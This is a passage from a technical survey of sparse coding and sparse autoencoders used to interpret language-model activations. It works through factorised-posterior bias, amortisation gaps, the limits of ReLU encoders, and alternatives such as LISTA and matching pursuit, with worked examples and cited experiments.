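A factorised posterior keeps some uncertainty but treats the entries of the code as independent. Consider two unit directions with cosine $c$, Gaussian codes of unit variance and noise variance $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. The exact posterior is Gaussian, and the inverse of its covariance is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{0.1}\begin{pmatrix}1.1 & c\\ c & 1.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

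The off-diagonal entries represent explaining away. If the directions overlap and latent 1 accounts for more of the activation, less is left for latent 2, so a high value for one makes a low value for the other more likely. A factorised $q$ can't represent this dependence. The best one has the correct mean and gives each entry a variance of $1/\Lambda_{ii} = 0.1/1.1$, about 0.091. The remaining divergence is

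$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{\Lambda_{11}\Lambda_{22}}{\det \Lambda} = -\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1 - \tfrac{100}{121}c^2\right).$$

The table gives this divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The last column gives the cosine that maximises the bound for unit-length directions in two dimensions, with unlimited data and a known noise level.

| True cosine | Divergence | Exact variance | Factorised variance | Learned cosine |
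|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.091 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.376 | 0.193 | 0.091 | 0.47 |

The factorised variance is the same in every row, although the exact variance doubles, so the approximation is most overconfident where it is least accurate. In the last row, the learned directions are 62 degrees apart instead of 37. Moving them apart worsens the fit by 0.117 nats per activation but reduces the divergence by 0.273 nats. Reducing the noise doesn't solve the problem, because the learned cosine for the last row rises only to 0.5 as $\sigma^2$ approaches zero.

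The point estimate leads to exactly the same learned cosines. For unit-length directions in two dimensions, the divergence is a constant minus $\tfrac12\ln\det\Sigma_D$. Subtracting it from the log-likelihood cancels the determinant and leaves the point-estimate objective plus a constant. (The technical report describes the factorised method as the more biased of the two, but its formula for this divergence lacks the factor of ½ that its general expression contains. With the factor restored, the difference disappears.)

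When the lengths are free, a factorised posterior is an improvement because the variances it keeps stop directions from growing without limit. It has a milder, opposite bias. Turner and colleagues find that the learned length of an overlapping direction is too small, because the divergence increases with that length.

### Why the bound is highest for orthogonal axes

In the table, there is a trade-off between fit and divergence because the lengths are fixed. If the lengths can vary and the codes are Gaussian, the directions can become orthogonal without worsening the fit. The likelihood depends on the dictionary $D$ only through $DD^\top$, and replacing $D$ with $DR$ for any rotation $R$ leaves $DD^\top$ unchanged, so both dictionaries fit the data equally well.

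The divergence does distinguish between them. For a general dictionary it is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\sum_i \ln(\sigma^2 + \|d_i\|^2) - \ln\det(\sigma^2 I + D^\top D)\Big].$$

A rotation leaves the determinant unchanged. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a matrix like this one is at most the product of its diagonal entries, with equality only if the off-diagonal entries are zero. The divergence is therefore zero when the directions are orthogonal and positive otherwise. Among equally good Gaussian fits, the bound is highest for orthogonal directions, which are also the directions that principal component analysis (PCA) finds.

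Two unit vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$ with cosine 0.8 give the same Gaussian fit as the perpendicular vectors $(d_1+d_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(d_1-d_2)/\sqrt2$, which have lengths 1.34 and 0.45. The bound is 0.376 nats higher for the perpendicular pair, so if $d_1$ and $d_2$ are features of the network, the learned latents are their sum and difference.

When the codes are sparse, the true directions fit the data better than their sum and difference. If the codes follow a Laplace distribution and there is almost no noise, the advantage is only 0.121 nats per activation. The divergence at the true directions is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-c^2)$, or 0.51 nats at a cosine of 0.8, so the bound is still higher for the sum and difference. The true directions have the higher bound only when the cosine is below about 0.46.

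This conflict arises in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to separate a mixture into independent sources whose directions may overlap. Ilin and Valpola (2003) showed in *On the Effect of the Form of the Posterior Approximation* that treating the sources as independent in the posterior favours solutions with orthogonal mixing directions. The ICA model legitimately assumes that the sources are independent in the prior, but this doesn't imply that they are independent in the posterior, because two independent causes become dependent once someone observes their combined effect.

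A similar bias can help variational autoencoders (VAEs) learn interpretable features. A VAE has two networks. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a random sample of the latents. VAEs often learn latents that correspond to separate, recognisable properties of images, although their standard Gaussian prior favours no particular set of axes. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) attributes this to the combination of the encoder's separate variances and the sampling noise. Together they make the decoder locally orthogonal, meaning that small changes to different latents move the output in perpendicular directions.

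The two-direction calculation explains the mechanism if the decoder is approximately linear near a given code. Let $J_i$ be the change in the output per unit change in latent $i$. Noise in that latent increases the reconstruction error in proportion to $\|J_i\|^2$, so the encoder's best variance for it is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \|J_i\|^2)$. The remaining loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i\ln(1+\|J_i\|^2/\sigma^2)$, and among rotated versions of the same local map it is lowest when the $J_i$ are perpendicular. The result looks like successful feature discovery when the real properties also affect the data in perpendicular directions. Features in superposition can't all be perpendicular, because there are more of them than dimensions.

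### A looser bound can be less biased

Turner and colleagues tested whether a more realistic approximation reduces the bias, using a model with two hidden quantities that change over two time steps. Each quantity starts at a random value, and its second value is $\lambda$ times the first plus noise. The observation at each step is the sum of the two quantities plus more noise. All the distributions are Gaussian, so the exact likelihood has a formula.

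In the posterior, $\lambda$ links successive values of the same quantity, and explaining away links the two quantities at the same step. Turner and colleagues compared four approximations: one treated all four hidden values as independent, one kept only the links over time, one kept only the links between quantities, and the last was a point estimate. They generated more than 10,000 samples with $\lambda = 0.9$ and learned one parameter at a time.

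All four methods underestimated $\lambda$. The method that kept the links over time was the least biased. The other three gave identical estimates, even though the fully independent approximation had a looser bound than the one that kept links between quantities.

The fully independent approximation estimated the observation noise best of the four. Keeping the links over time led to an overestimate, and keeping the links between quantities led to an underestimate. The fully independent approximation had both errors, which partly cancelled. The point estimate failed completely because hidden values that explain the data perfectly let the learned noise shrink to zero.

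This advantage depended on the true parameters, and it disappeared when Turner and colleagues learned two parameters at once. The biases were then often very large. Different true parameters also led to the same estimates, so a researcher could not correct the bias from the estimates alone.

The technical report includes an example closer to sparse coding, with two hidden sources and one observed number. Each source comes from either a narrow or a wide Gaussian, and the difference in width sets how sparse it is. The approximation ignores the dependence between a source's value and which Gaussian produced it. The exact likelihood peaks at the true sparsity, but the bound peaks at zero sparsity, where the two Gaussians are the same. A researcher using this bound to test for sparsity would wrongly conclude that the sources weren't sparse.

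### Pruned latents and posterior collapse

Another way to reduce the divergence is to stop using a latent. If a direction has zero length, the activation carries no information about its latent, so the posterior for that latent is the prior, which a factorised distribution represents exactly. In a VAE, this is called posterior collapse, and the encoder returns the prior for some latents whatever the input.

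The three directions at 120 degrees show why superposition is vulnerable to pruning. With Gaussian codes, they contribute $DD^\top = 1.5\,I$ to the covariance. Two perpendicular directions of length $\sqrt{1.5}$, plus a third of length zero, give the same covariance and so fit equally well. At a noise variance of 0.1, the factorised divergence is 0.82 nats for the three-direction dictionary and zero for the pruned one. At a noise variance of 0.01, the divergence for the three-direction dictionary rises to 1.9 nats.

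At low noise, the exact posterior is confined to a line of codes that runs diagonally across the three latents. A factorised distribution can cover only a short piece of this line, so its divergence from the exact posterior grows as the noise falls. If the codes are sparse, the three-direction dictionary fits the data better than the dictionary that has lost a feature. But with a smooth prior such as the Laplace, this advantage stays finite while the divergence keeps growing, so at low enough noise the bound is higher for the dictionary that has lost a feature.

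Some pruning is correct, because exact maximum likelihood also shrinks a direction to zero if the data vary no more along it than the noise would explain. Counting unused latents therefore doesn't measure the bias. Comparing the pruned dictionary with the one learned by exact inference is a better test. Ordinary SAEs also have latents that never fire, but they have no posterior to collapse, so their unused latents have other causes.

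### Three remedies and how to check them

**Sampling** draws codes from the exact posterior, usually with a Markov chain that makes many small random changes to a code. Averaging the update $(x - Ds)s^\top$ over the samples approximates the ideal dictionary update without assuming independence. Errors arise when the chain stops too early, because it may not have moved from one explanation of the activation to another that is equally plausible, and the samples then omit some of the uncertainty. For Gaussian codes, the samples can be checked against an exact formula, which gives a variance of 0.193 for two directions with cosine 0.8. Sparse codes have no such formula, so the closest available check is to compare long chains from different starting points.

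**Truncated posteriors** restrict the calculation to a limited collection of latent sets, an approach that Lücke and Eggert developed for sparse models in 2010. Within the collection $\mathcal K$, the approximation keeps the exact posterior and rescales it to sum to 1. Its divergence is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} = -\ln P(\mathcal K \mid x, D),$$

which depends only on how much posterior probability the collection contains. Latents in the same set can remain dependent, so overlapping directions have no automatic cost.

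In a small model, a researcher can check this by listing every set of latents. One example uses the three directions at 120 degrees, with each feature present with probability 0.1 and having a Gaussian strength of unit variance. If the noise variance is 0.1 and the activation is $1.5\,d_1$, the set containing only latent 1 has 91% of the posterior probability, so an approximation restricted to that set has a divergence of 0.094 nats from the exact posterior. Adding the two pairs that include latent 1 raises the share to 98% and lowers the divergence to 0.020 nats. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has too many sets to list, so the method must predict which ones are plausible. This puts a dictionary at a disadvantage if its correct sets are hard to predict.

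Barello, Charles and Pillow introduced **sparse-coding variational autoencoders** in 2018. These models keep the linear dictionary and sparse prior of sparse coding, and train a neural network to predict a distribution over codes. The distribution includes uncertainty about the codes, so dictionary directions don't grow without limit. If it treats latents as independent, the directions are still pushed towards orthogonality. Using one network for every activation also adds an amortisation gap, the extra loss from predicting a code instead of optimising it.

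Importance sampling can measure the divergence almost exactly for a variational autoencoder. It draws many codes from $q$ and averages $p(x,s \mid D)/q(s)$, which converges to the true likelihood. Subtracting the bound from the logarithm of this average estimates the divergence. The estimate becomes unreliable when $q$ is too narrow. In the two-direction example, the ratio has infinite variance once the cosine reaches 0.55, so a few rare samples dominate the average where the check is most needed. A Gaussian $q$ with a full covariance matrix would remove the divergence in that example, but for 16,384 latents the matrix has about 134 million distinct entries per activation.

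### Variational SAEs on language-model activations

A variational SAE is an SAE with an explicit distribution over codes. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a version based on the Top-K SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero. Their encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance for each latent, samples a value from each Gaussian, and keeps the 256 values that are largest in absolute size. The loss is the reconstruction error plus $\beta$ times the divergence of these Gaussians from a standard normal prior. Baker and Li hoped the noise would limit how much information each latent could carry and so encourage more general features.

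Baker and Li trained these models, with 2,048 latents, on the 512-dimensional residual stream of a one-layer language model. They repeated most configurations with 13 random seeds. The released version of the method fixes every variance at 1 and doesn't sample in the encoder. The divergence then reduces to $\tfrac12\|\mu\|^2$, so the model is an ordinary Top-K SAE with a penalty on squared activations.

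The two implementations initially gave clearly different results. Baker and Li traced the difference to five details, including the starting scale of the decoder and how its gradients were handled. Once they matched all five, the difference in FVE was 0.0003, too small to distinguish from chance. Earlier gaps between the methods were therefore not evidence that variational inference helps.

There is also no reason to expect the squared penalty to produce general features. If one latent contributes a value $v$ along a unit direction, the sum of squares is $v^2$. Splitting that value equally between two latents with the same direction reduces the sum to $v^2/2$, so the penalty favors duplicate latents.

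Turning on sampling made reconstruction much worse. FVE fell from 0.900 for the Top-K SAE to 0.329 at the smallest non-zero weight on the divergence term, $\beta = 10^{-4}$, and to zero by $\beta = 10^{-2}$. Removing the divergence term raised FVE only to 0.351, so sampling noise caused about 96% of the drop at $\beta = 10^{-4}$.

The noise changes which latents the model selects. In a trained Top-K SAE, the median difference between the last latent selected and the first one rejected was 0.0001, while the smallest noise the variational model allowed had a standard deviation of about 0.05. When Baker and Li passed the same token through one trained model twice, the two sets of latents shared 11% of their combined members, compared with 7% for random sets. Of the latents selected in one pass, 24% had a mean of zero and were active only because of noise.

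Baker and Li also tried JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold instead of fixing the number of active latents. The selected sets were much more stable, but at the highest noise levels the average number of active latents fell to 122 and 203, against a target of 256. At settings where the number stayed near the target, FVE reached at most 0.785, compared with 0.921 without noise.

These experiments used a single small model at one layer and did not measure whether a factorised posterior pushes SAE directions apart. They are also a weak test of probabilistic sparse coding, because the prior is a standard normal, under which almost every latent is active, and all the sparsity comes from the selection step. Baker and Li suggest making the selection of a latent random, separately from its value, or using a prior that gives exact zeros a positive probability. They also point to VAEase,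 a hybrid of SAEs and VAEs. Lu and colleagues reported in 2025 that it learns sparser representations than either method at equal capacity.

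## The sparse autoencoder's encoder as a shortcut for inference

A standard SAE uses one code per activation, as the original sparse coding method does, but it predicts that code instead of searching for it. A single trained function, the encoder, makes the predictions for all activations. This is amortised inference. Training the encoder takes a lot of computation, but computing each code afterwards takes very little. However, the predicted code may be worse than the one a search would have found.

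### Architecture and training

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and applies a simple non-linear function. The decoder multiplies the resulting code by the dictionary:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Da + b.$$

The matrix $W_e$ has one row per latent, and $b_e$ sets each latent's threshold. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ and the decoder adds it back. The ReLU acts on each latent separately, so a latent is active whenever its own weighted sum is positive.

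Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the language model on text and collect a batch of activations.
2. Encode and decode each activation.
3. Compute the loss, usually $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$ in early SAEs, and move the encoder and the dictionary a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Rescale the dictionary directions to unit length.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ran a loop of this kind on 512 million tokens. They drew random batches of 2,048 activations from a buffer of 500,000 and refilled the buffer whenever it was half empty.

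In sparse coding, an algorithm can change the code of one activation without affecting the codes of others. In an SAE, all codes depend on the same weights, so changing the weights to improve one code may make others worse.

The encoder is closely related to ISTA, the iterative solver for the L1 problem. Starting from a code of zero, the first round of non-negative ISTA gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(\eta D^\top x - \eta\lambda)$, which is an SAE encoder with $W_e = \eta D^\top$, thresholds of $-\eta\lambda$ and no offset. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents SAEs as one-layer relatives of networks that imitate ISTA. An SAE stops after one round, but training can find better weights for that round than the ones in ISTA.

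Stopping early is much faster. On a single A10G graphics card, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports about 1.8 million tokens per second for a trained encoder, compared with 13,000 for orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that adds one latent at a time and refits all the selected values after each addition.

### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap measures how much worse the encoder's code is than the best code for the same activation and dictionary. With $f$ for the encoder and $Q$ for the L1 objective,

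$$Q(a; x, D) = \tfrac12\|x-Da\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1,$$

$$\Delta(x) = Q\big(f(x); x, D\big) - \min_a Q(a; x, D) \ \ge 0.$$

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, apart from the factor of ½. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead use the term for the difference between the two codes, and O'Neill and colleagues use it for any failure to recover the true code.

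The gap is different from reconstruction error. If the dictionary lacks a feature, reconstruction can be poor even when the encoder finds the best possible code and the gap is zero. An encoder's code can also reconstruct an activation perfectly and still leave a positive gap, because its L1 norm is larger than necessary.

The gap is also separate from the error caused by a simplified posterior. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, introduced this distinction for VAEs. If $q$ is the encoder's distribution, $q^*$ is the best distribution in the same family and $F$ is the variational bound, then

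$$\log p(x) - F(q) = \underbrace{\log p(x) - F(q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{F(q^*) - F(q)}_{\text{amortisation gap}}.$$

The approximation gap is the divergence that remains when the family is too simple for the exact posterior. A better encoder can't reduce it for a fixed decoder. To measure the two gaps, Cremer and colleagues trained VAEs on three sets of images and then optimised the distribution separately for each of a sample of training images. The results for factorised Gaussians, in nats per image, were:

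| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

Amortisation caused more than half of the total error on the two harder data sets. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap to 1.11 on MNIST and 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST.

They also found evidence that the decoder adapts to the approximation it is trained with. They compared two decoders trained on MNIST, one with factorised Gaussians and one with a more flexible family. The best factorised Gaussians were 1.43 nats short of the estimated log-likelihood for the first decoder and 24.6 nats short for the second, so only the first had learned posteriors that factorised Gaussians fit well.

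An SAE returns a single point instead of a distribution, so even a perfect encoder would still have the biases of point estimates. The VAE result also suggests that a small gap in a trained SAE could mean either that the encoder is accurate or that the dictionary has adapted to the codes the encoder can produce.

### Three directions that a ReLU encoder can't separate

A small example shows what the encoder misses when it treats each latent separately. Take the directions

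$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=(0,1),\qquad d_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1),$$

and suppose that exactly one feature is present, with any positive strength $t$. The activation is then $t\,d_1$, $t\,d_2$ or $t\,d_3$, and a person looking at a plot could tell at once which feature produced it.

Latent 3 should fire on $t\,d_3$ and be silent on $t\,d_1$ and $t\,d_2$. Let its weights be $w$ and its bias $c$. Silence on every positive multiple of $d_1$ requires $t\,(w\cdot d_1) + c \le 0$ for all $t>0$. Very large values of $t$ force $w\cdot d_1 \le 0$, and very small values force $c \le 0$. In the same way, $w\cdot d_2 \le 0$. But

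$$w\cdot d_3 = \frac{w\cdot d_1 + w\cdot d_2}{\sqrt2} \le 0,$$

so the latent is also silent on every multiple of $d_3$. No choice of weights avoids this.

If strengths never exceed 1, a negative bias gives a partial solution. With $w=(1,1)$ and $c=-1$, the latent does not fire on features 1 and 2, but it fires on feature 3 only when that feature's strength is above 0.71.

A per-sample solver finds the right latent at any strength above the penalty. For an input $t\,d_3$ and a penalty of $\lambda$, the best non-negative code is $(0, 0, t-\lambda)$, which is correct apart from the usual shrinkage. Using latents 1 and 2 instead incurs a larger penalty, because reconstructing $d_3$ from them takes a total weight of 1.41 rather than 1.

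Keeping only the latent with the largest projection also works. The projections of $t\,d_3$ onto the three directions are $0.71t$, $0.71t$ and $t$, so the encoder keeps latent 3. For $t\,d_1$ they are $t$, 0 and $0.71t$, so it keeps latent 1. The largest projection equals the true strength in every case. This encoder uses one matrix multiplication, like the ReLU encoder, but whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents' projections. For $t\,d_1$, latent 3 has a positive projection but is switched off because latent 1 has a larger one.

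This failure may raise the loss only slightly. Suppose $\lambda=0.1$ and an encoder sets latents 1 and 2 to the two entries of the activation minus 0.1, with negative values set to zero, and never uses latent 3. Its codes for $d_1$ and $d_2$ are optimal. For $d_3$, it returns (0.61, 0.61, 0), which gives an objective of 0.131 instead of the optimal 0.095. The amortisation gap is only 0.036, although the encoder misses feature 3 completely. Training on reconstruction can't correct the third dictionary direction, because the gradient for a direction is zero when its latent is inactive.

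### The theorem of O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt

The three-direction example depends on $d_3$ lying between the other two directions. The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues applies to any dictionary with more directions than dimensions, provided that features can occur together. It assumes that:

- there are $N$ features, of which at most $K$ are present at once, with $K \ge 2$;
- the dictionary maps them linearly into $M$ dimensions, where $M$ is smaller than $N$ but at least $K\log(N/K)$;
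- the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property, so an unrestricted solver could recover the codes;
- the encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU.

Under these conditions, no such encoder recovers every allowed code exactly, even if the solver is allowed to get signs wrong.

The proof compares the number of features with the rank of a matrix. Let $P = W_eD$, so that $P_{ij}$ is the weighted sum that latent $i$ receives when only feature $j$ is present, with strength 1. Ignoring biases, exact recovery has three consequences:

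1. When feature $i$ is present alone with strength 1, latent $i$ must equal 1, so $P_{ii}=1$.
2. When features $i$ and $j$ are both present with strength 1, latent $i$ must still equal 1. The weighted sum is now $P_{ii}+P_{ij}$, so $P_{ij}=0$.
3. Since this holds for every pair, $P$ is the identity matrix, which has rank $N$.

But $P$ is the product of a map into $M$ dimensions and a map out of them, so its rank is at most $M < N$, a contradiction. Adding biases doesn't avoid this, because $P$ would still have to be diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal.

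The theorem rules out exact recovery of all codes, but it doesn't establish how large the errors are. An encoder could be wrong by only 0.001 on a few rare combinations and still be consistent with the theorem. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier results by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019) are compatible with theirs. Those results show that a one-layer encoder finds the right latents with high probability if the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary.

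The proof also relies on the ReLU acting on each latent separately. A Top-K encoder instead keeps only the K largest values, so unwanted positive sums are harmless as long as they are not among them. The values it keeps are still linear in the activation, so step 2 still rules out exact strengths for all pairs when strengths vary. But a Top-K encoder could still select the right set of latents, and a least-squares fit on that set would then recover the strengths.

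Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related limit that holds even if another function replaces the ReLU. In their model, each feature is independently on or off, and the activation includes Gaussian noise. If feature $i$'s direction overlaps with another feature's direction without being parallel to it, any function of a single weighted sum of the activation's entries will, for some activations, give the wrong probability that feature $i$ is present.

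The reason is explaining away, which makes the correct probability depend on at least two projections, whereas a one-layer encoder gives each latent only one. Overlap between features is enough to cause the problem, even if there are fewer features than dimensions. Like the rank argument, this result shows only that the encoder can't be exact and doesn't bound its typical error.

### How large the gap is in experiments

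O'Neill and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, where each sample contained exactly 3 features. They compared an SAE with sparse coding, an MLP encoder (which has at least one extra hidden layer), and an SAE whose encoder they replaced with a per-sample solver after training. They scored each method by its MCC, which is 1 for perfect recovery.

**Known codes.** The encoders were first trained directly on the true codes, so no dictionary had to be learned. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE. MLPs of every width passed the SAE's final score after roughly the same total computation.

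Next, they fixed the true dictionary and trained the encoders to reconstruct the activations. The MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and the per-sample solver, which started from the SAE's codes, did best.

In the last setting, neither the codes nor the dictionary was known, and each method had to learn both from 1,024 training samples. Sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than the other methods, which performed similarly to each other. Sparse coding and the MLP both recovered the dictionary about 10% better than the SAE. The MLP's more expressive encoder therefore improved the learned dictionary, though it made little difference to the codes.

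Sparse coding outperformed the SAE for almost all the tested combinations of features, dimensions and sparsity. Its advantage was larger where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. With 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 features present, the MLP's advantage over the SAE in the known-code setting was slightly larger than in the small experiment. When some features were much more common than others, sparse coding still did best in the setting where nothing was known, but by a smaller margin.

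These experiments are better evidence that the gap exists than of its size in practice. The features were uncorrelated, the number present in each example never varied, and the SAEs were basic versions without Top-K or JumpReLU. The sparse coding implementation was also basic, and an established solver did better than the methods in the main comparison. The feature strengths came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU can't output negative values, so these negative strengths may account for some of the error in the absolute scores.

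O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each method learned a dictionary of 16,896 directions. The MLP encoder had one hidden layer of 8,448 units. For sparse coding, they ran 100 steps per batch of a locally competitive algorithm, in which active latents suppress others with overlapping directions.

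For each of 500 latents sampled from each method, GPT-4o wrote an explanation based on the ten tokens that activated the latent most and the output words it promoted. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to judge which of at least ten new examples activated the latent. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed examples and false alarms, had a median of 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding.

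| Method | Normalised error | Average active latents | Latents that never fired | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The MLP achieved its higher F1 score with lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents than the SAE, but twice as many of its latents never fired. The sparse coding result is harder to interpret because none of its values were exactly zero, and the figure of 18.6 counts only those above $10^{-5}$. O'Neill and colleagues attribute its low score to not having optimised the method for this scale. They have no explanation for the MLP's advantage.

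The scoring used only the strongest activations, where latents tend to look most consistent. The reported significance test is also unreliable, because its Kruskal–Wallis $H$ of 1,856 exceeds 1,499, the maximum possible for 1,500 scores. The difference between the medians is still large.

### Whether a weak encoder is an advantage

A larger amortisation gap might be worth accepting if the encoder's limits keep out features that the network doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this concern about unused features to Bricken and colleagues, who preferred a simple encoder in 2023. Like the encoder, an MLP neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a non-linear function, so the next layer may be unable to recover a feature that takes 100 rounds of optimisation to find.

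O'Neill and colleagues reply that the restriction is too severe because activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. They also cite the F1 scores as evidence that interpretability does not require a simple encoder.

The three-direction example supports the first part of this reply. No single ReLU neuron can isolate feature 3, but the expression

$$x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

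does so at every strength. It is zero for features 1 and 2, and $0.71t$ for feature 3. A transformer can compute it with one neuron and the residual stream, which carries $x_1$ forward unchanged. An SAE encoder can't, so a feature beyond its reach may still be within the network's reach.

In the same example, a stronger encoder can still give the wrong explanation. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is $(1,1)$, which is also feature 3 at strength 1.41. A stronger encoder selects feature 3 because that code is sparser, but the code is wrong if the network treats the input as two separate features. Optimising the objective more accurately doesn't fix this error, because the wrong code scores better on the objective.

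The F1 scores show that GPT-4o can predict when the MLP's latents fire, but they don't show that later layers of GPT-2 use those latents.

*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) gives another argument for a weak encoder. It argues that an overly expressive encoder can harm a VAE's performance on new data, and that limiting it can stop both the encoder and the decoder from overfitting. This matters most when training data are scarce, so the argument is weaker for SAEs trained on hundreds of millions of activations that they see only once.

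### Learned ISTA

An encoder can also take a few steps instead of one or several hundred. Gregor and LeCun proposed a network of this kind, learned ISTA or LISTA, in 2010. It starts from the observation that each round of ISTA has the form of a neural network layer. In the notation of *SC-VAE* (2023), with $a^{(0)}=0$,

$$a^{(t+1)} = h_\theta\big(W_e x + S a^{(t)}\big), \qquad W_e = \tfrac1L D^\top,\qquad S = I - \tfrac1L D^\top D.$$

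The function $h_\theta$ is ISTA's threshold step, with threshold $\theta$, and $1/L$ is the step size. The matrix $S$ makes latents compete. Its entry for latents $i$ and $j$ is $-d_i\cdot d_j/L$, so an active latent suppresses others with similar directions.

LISTA runs a fixed number of rounds and learns $W_e$, $S$ and $\theta$ from data instead of calculating them from the dictionary. With one round, it reduces to the SAE encoder. A version with more rounds can start as an exact copy of ISTA and improve through training. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) describes a smaller version that is easier to train because it learns only the step size of each round.

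The three directions show why learning the weights can help. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a step size of ½, non-negative ISTA takes 43 rounds to switch off latents 1 and 2 when the activation is $d_3$. A network with the LISTA form needs only two rounds if its weights are

$$W_e = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\\ \tfrac1{\sqrt2}&\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\-\tfrac1{\sqrt2}&-\tfrac1{\sqrt2}&0\end{pmatrix},$$

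with a ReLU and no threshold. For $t\,d_1$, the first round gives $(t, 0, 0.71t)$. In the second, latent 1 suppresses latent 3, which leaves $(t,0,0)$. For $t\,d_3$, both rounds give $(0,0,t)$. The network is exact at every strength, but only for activations with one feature. These weights are tuned to the inputs they will meet, whereas ISTA works for any input.

According to the review *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019), Gregor and LeCun found that LISTA reached a given accuracy about 20 times faster than an accelerated form of ISTA. *Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* (2020) describes two ways to train LISTA. The first, which requires a known dictionary, solves the L1 problem for many examples and trains the network to reproduce the solutions. The second trains the network as an autoencoder and learns the dictionary at the same time, as an SAE does.

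Nelson and colleagues used the second approach in an SAE whose encoder ran for five rounds, each keeping the 40 entries with the largest absolute values. They trained several copies from different random starts and measured how well the copies agreed. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, replacing a one-step encoder with this one reduced the reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001 and raised the overlap between different copies' sets of active latents from 49% to almost 100%.

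The results on real activations were mixed. In the language model Pythia-160M, the error fell from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between copies fell from 53% to 38%. The average cosine similarity between matched dictionary directions dropped from 0.86 to 0.80. The same pattern appeared in DINOv2, a vision model.

Nelson and colleagues' five-round encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the versions they tried on Pythia-160M, but its copies agreed less with one another. They conclude from this that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, not the encoder's expressiveness. Another possible explanation is that real activations aren't exact sums of 40 fixed directions. A more flexible encoder could then fit the remainder in many different ways, and lower error would not imply more accurate features.

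### Matching-pursuit SAEs

Matching pursuit makes latents compete differently, by adding them to the code one at a time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) use it as the encoder in an SAE called the MP-SAE. The encoder first subtracts a learned offset from the activation. It then runs for a fixed number of rounds, $T$, each time selecting a latent and subtracting its contribution from the remainder, so at most $T$ latents are active. A Top-K encoder computes its matches once, whereas an MP-SAE recomputes them after each selection. If the activation is $d_3$ and both encoders can use two latents, a Top-K encoder with $W_e = D^\top$ selects latent 3 and also latent 1 or 2, which have projections of 0.71. The MP-SAE selects latent 3, which reduces the remainder to zero, so the other latents stay at zero.

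Each subtraction makes the remainder perpendicular to the direction just selected, but not necessarily to earlier ones. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits the values of all selected directions together, which guarantees that the remainder is perpendicular to all of them. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that the MP-SAE's remainders are often nearly perpendicular to all selected directions even without this refitting.

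Refitting can't undo a wrong choice of latent. Suppose feature 1 is present with strength 1 and feature 3 with strength 0.8, so the activation is about (1.57, 0.57). Its projections onto the three latents are 1.57, 0.57 and 1.51. Matching pursuit selects latent 1 first, which leaves a residual of $(0, 0.57)$, and then selects latent 2. The code (1.57, 0.57, 0) has the right number of active latents and reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it contains feature 2 instead of feature 3. An L1 solver with a small penalty selects latents 1 and 3, because their total weight is 1.8 instead of 2.13. Since matching pursuit leaves no reconstruction error, this activation provides no training signal to correct the mistake.

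## Biases from the sparsity penalty and the training procedure

The shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes would remain even with a perfect encoder. Suppose an activation contains one feature, with strength $s$ along a unit direction. The usual SAE loss for a non-negative value $a$ is

$$(s-a)^2 + \lambda a.$$

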